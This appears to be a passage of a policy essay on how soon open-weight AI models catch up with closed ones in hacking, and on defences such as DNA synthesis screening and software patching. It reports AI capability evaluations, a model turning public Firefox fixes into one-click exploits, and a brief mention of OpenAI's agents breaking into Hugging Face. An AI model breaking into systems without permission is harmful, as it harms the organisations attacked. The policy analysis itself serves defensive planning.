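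The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each. The easiest tasks would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally take a specialist with ten years' experience. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

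AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no staff or software defending them, so the results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

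In AISI's 2025 tests, open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months. The lag may not keep shrinking, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking that open models had yet to match. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. None of these tests measures the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter.

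### A defence that takes a year

If a closed model released in January can find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed, then with a lag of four to seven months, an open model with the same ability would become available to download between May and August. A defence that takes a year to build would not be ready until the following January, so for five to eight months anyone able to run the open model could use it against unprotected targets.

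Attackers would get the ability at different times. The first open model to match the closed one would probably be very large, like Kimi K3, so people running it privately would have to pay for computing power or accept slow output. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched frontier models within a year. The defence might therefore be ready at about the time hobbyists could run such a model, but too late to stop better-equipped attackers.

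Defenders can gain time by starting before the closed model is public. If its developer gave them access in November, two months before release, they would finish the following November and cut the exposed period to between three and six months.

Governments often need longer than a year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American framework for DNA screening within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to ask whether they had done it. The Congressional Research Service could not find out either, according to Legis1 (2026). The White House issued the policy on 5 November 2026. It takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order, which is at least four times as long as AISI's estimate of the lag.

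### Why DNA suppliers are a control point

An attacker can learn from a model how to make a virus, but still needs physical material. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA. Laboratories also use synthetic DNA to develop drugs and crops, and they usually order it online from specialised companies. There are far fewer suppliers than people with copies of a model, and each supplier sees which sequence a customer wants. A regulator can also test a supplier by placing an order.

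In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and other DNA suppliers screen orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

American suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for about two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces the first screening software to the mid-2000s and the first government guidance to 2010. Competition weakens a voluntary system because checks cost money and delay orders, and a company that skips them can win the customers that a careful one turns away. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that compulsory screening would remove this disadvantage and probably make each check cheaper, because suppliers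 could spread the cost of the tools over many more orders.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that, in tests, several American companies were willing to ship fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. The fragments are not whole viruses, and the finding does not show what share of suppliers are careless. ARI also quotes Emily Leproust, head of the supplier Twist Bioscience, who acknowledges that some companies are not "good actors", though she says most are.

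Screening by most suppliers would not be enough, because an attacker can choose where to buy. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If one supplier in five did not screen, an attacker picking at random would have a 20% chance of finding one that didn't, but an attacker who knew which suppliers were lax could go straight to them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public statements to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax.

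### Screening law in late 2026

Under the November policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software verified by the standards institute NIST. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and relied on them to certify themselves.

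A buyer who breaks the rule can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university, which gives universities a reason to monitor their laboratories.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays comments from the journal Science by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who says that a buyer could divide a purchase among several suppliers so that none sees enough to become suspicious. Shared records would help with this. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, from June 2026, argues that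 investigators could use them to trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked dangerous.

A bill introduced in the Senate in January 2026 would extend screening to private sales. It would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to check orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill, and California has considered its own. Neither federal bill had passed by mid-November.

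The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the June letter. Compulsory screening would cost their companies little and might weaken the case for restricting their models, so they have an interest in supporting it. But the proposal has merit regardless, because screening also hinders attackers who don't use AI.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have a general legal duty to screen in force yet. American rules may still affect suppliers there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

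### Benchtop machines and biological design tools

A laboratory can avoid suppliers by making DNA itself. The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements* announces that distributors will sell one manufacturer's machine in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The machine makes short single strands within hours, so researchers no longer have to wait for deliveries from Europe or the United States. Each sale also adds a place where somebody can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

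The American policy responds by making manufacturers build screening controls into new machines, which must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements, but doesn't require it. Old machines are a smaller problem than old model weights, however, because machines eventually wear out and nobody can copy one for free.

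Biological design tools are a harder problem. These are AI models trained on biological data that help scientists predict or design proteins and other molecules. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) explain that laws aimed at frontier models miss these tools because training them takes much less computing power. RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 130 million weights. Training it took about four weeks on eight chips and cost around $10,000. They estimate that the training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, which is about 1/270,000 of the threshold in the American state laws.

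Many of the developers are university groups or start-ups around the world. They usually publish their tools so other scientists can check and build on the work. A regulator would therefore have to find many small developers, most of whom couldn't afford the security measures expected of a large AI company.

These tools can weaken screening too. A database of known pathogens works best when a dangerous sequence resembles something already in it, and a design tool might produce one that works similarly but looks different. Screening systems will therefore need to judge what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. NTI wants Congress to let NIST test these systems against AI-designed sequences.

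As of 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no recorded attempt to misuse a design tool. They expected the first danger to come from state weapons programmes or existing research facilities, because turning a design into a weapon takes considerable skill. It also requires making physical material, so they included DNA screening among the seven most promising of their 25 proposed measures. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, so she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in a natural outbreak too.

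### Finding software flaws first

Software attacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker may need only a capable model and an internet connection, so defenders have to remove flaws in the software. Someone has to find each flaw, the maker has to write and publish a fix, and users have to install it.

Giving a developer's partners or government testers early access to a model mainly helps them find software flaws faster. Z.AI credits GLM-5.3 with finding more than 2,400 flaws, and a model can find them much faster than people can deal with them. A software maker still has to confirm each reported flaw and check that the repair doesn't break something else, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

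Users also take time to install repairs. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty program, its maker publishes a fix on 1 April, and the number still unprotected halves every two months. Between 1 May and 1 August, when an open model might catch up with a closed one from January, the number exposed would fall from about 7,100 to 2,500. Publishing the fix two months earlier would halve both numbers. Real delays vary enormously. A web browser may update itself overnight, while a hospital scanner can run the same software for years.

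A repair can even help attackers. Firefox's developers work largely in public, so a security fix may appear in the browser's code before users receive the update. Anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Early access could make some users less safe for a while if it leads to thousands of public fixes that reach them late. Software makers can reduce this danger by keeping a fix private until the update is ready to install.

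### Whether open models help defenders more

Open models give defenders and attackers the same abilities. Tse and colleagues argue that defenders who run and adapt a model themselves can respond faster and depend less on a few closed suppliers. Open release also helps the many small organisations that no developer would invite into an early-access programme.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

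AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also made the least progress. At these prices, a small software company can afford to search its own code repeatedly, but criminals can also afford to search other people's code. Defenders have one advantage, because a single repair can protect every user who installs it.

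Open models probably help most where a skilled team controls the software and can update it quickly. They help much less in a hospital or a small town's water utility, where the staff may not have the time to run a model or permission to change the equipment. Those organisations would benefit more if their suppliers had early access and installed the repairs for them.

### Who pays for the defence

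Water utilities deal with farm runoff in a similar way. A utility that draws from a polluted river can remove the nitrate without finding out which farm it came from. But its customers pay for the treatment, the river stays polluted, and households with their own wells get no benefit. In 2015 the water utility in Des Moines, Iowa, sued upstream drainage districts over the nitrate it had to remove, and a federal court dismissed the case two years later.

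| Defence | Who pays first | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating drinking water | The utility's customers | Households with private wells |
| Screening DNA orders | Suppliers and the laboratories that buy from them | Everyone, if one careless supplier sells to an attacker |
| Repairing software | Software makers, volunteers and users' technical staff | Organisations that install fixes late or use abandoned software |

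None of these rows includes frontier developers, although their models are one reason the work has become urgent. The case for charging them is that they are few, rich and easy to find, and that each new model they release shortens the time everyone else has to prepare. Their payments could also help fund NIST, which the November policy gives a great deal of work without guaranteeing the money to do it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that this money will arrive.

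One reasonable objection is that software makers created the flaws and might take less care if somebody else paid for repairs. Another is that a charge based on revenue would fall mainly on closed developers, who can still monitor their users, while a Chinese company that gives its weights away might pay nothing. Screening also protects people from attackers who don't use AI, so it makes sense for taxpayers to pay part of the cost.

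A small levy seems easier to defend than making developers pay for everything. With a levy of 0.1% of revenue, a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws would owe $500,000 a year. That would pay for nearly 6,000 of AISI's $85 test runs, but only a few engineers to repair the problems those tests found. Developers who give defenders free use of a model therefore leave them with the more expensive work of repair, unless the developers also pay for people to do it.

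An open-weight developer could have its own reason to help pay for repairs. In Tse and colleagues' framework, better defences increase the risk a society can absorb, so the developer could justify publishing a model sooner. Before the weights were released, someone other than the developer would need to check that users had installed the repairs.
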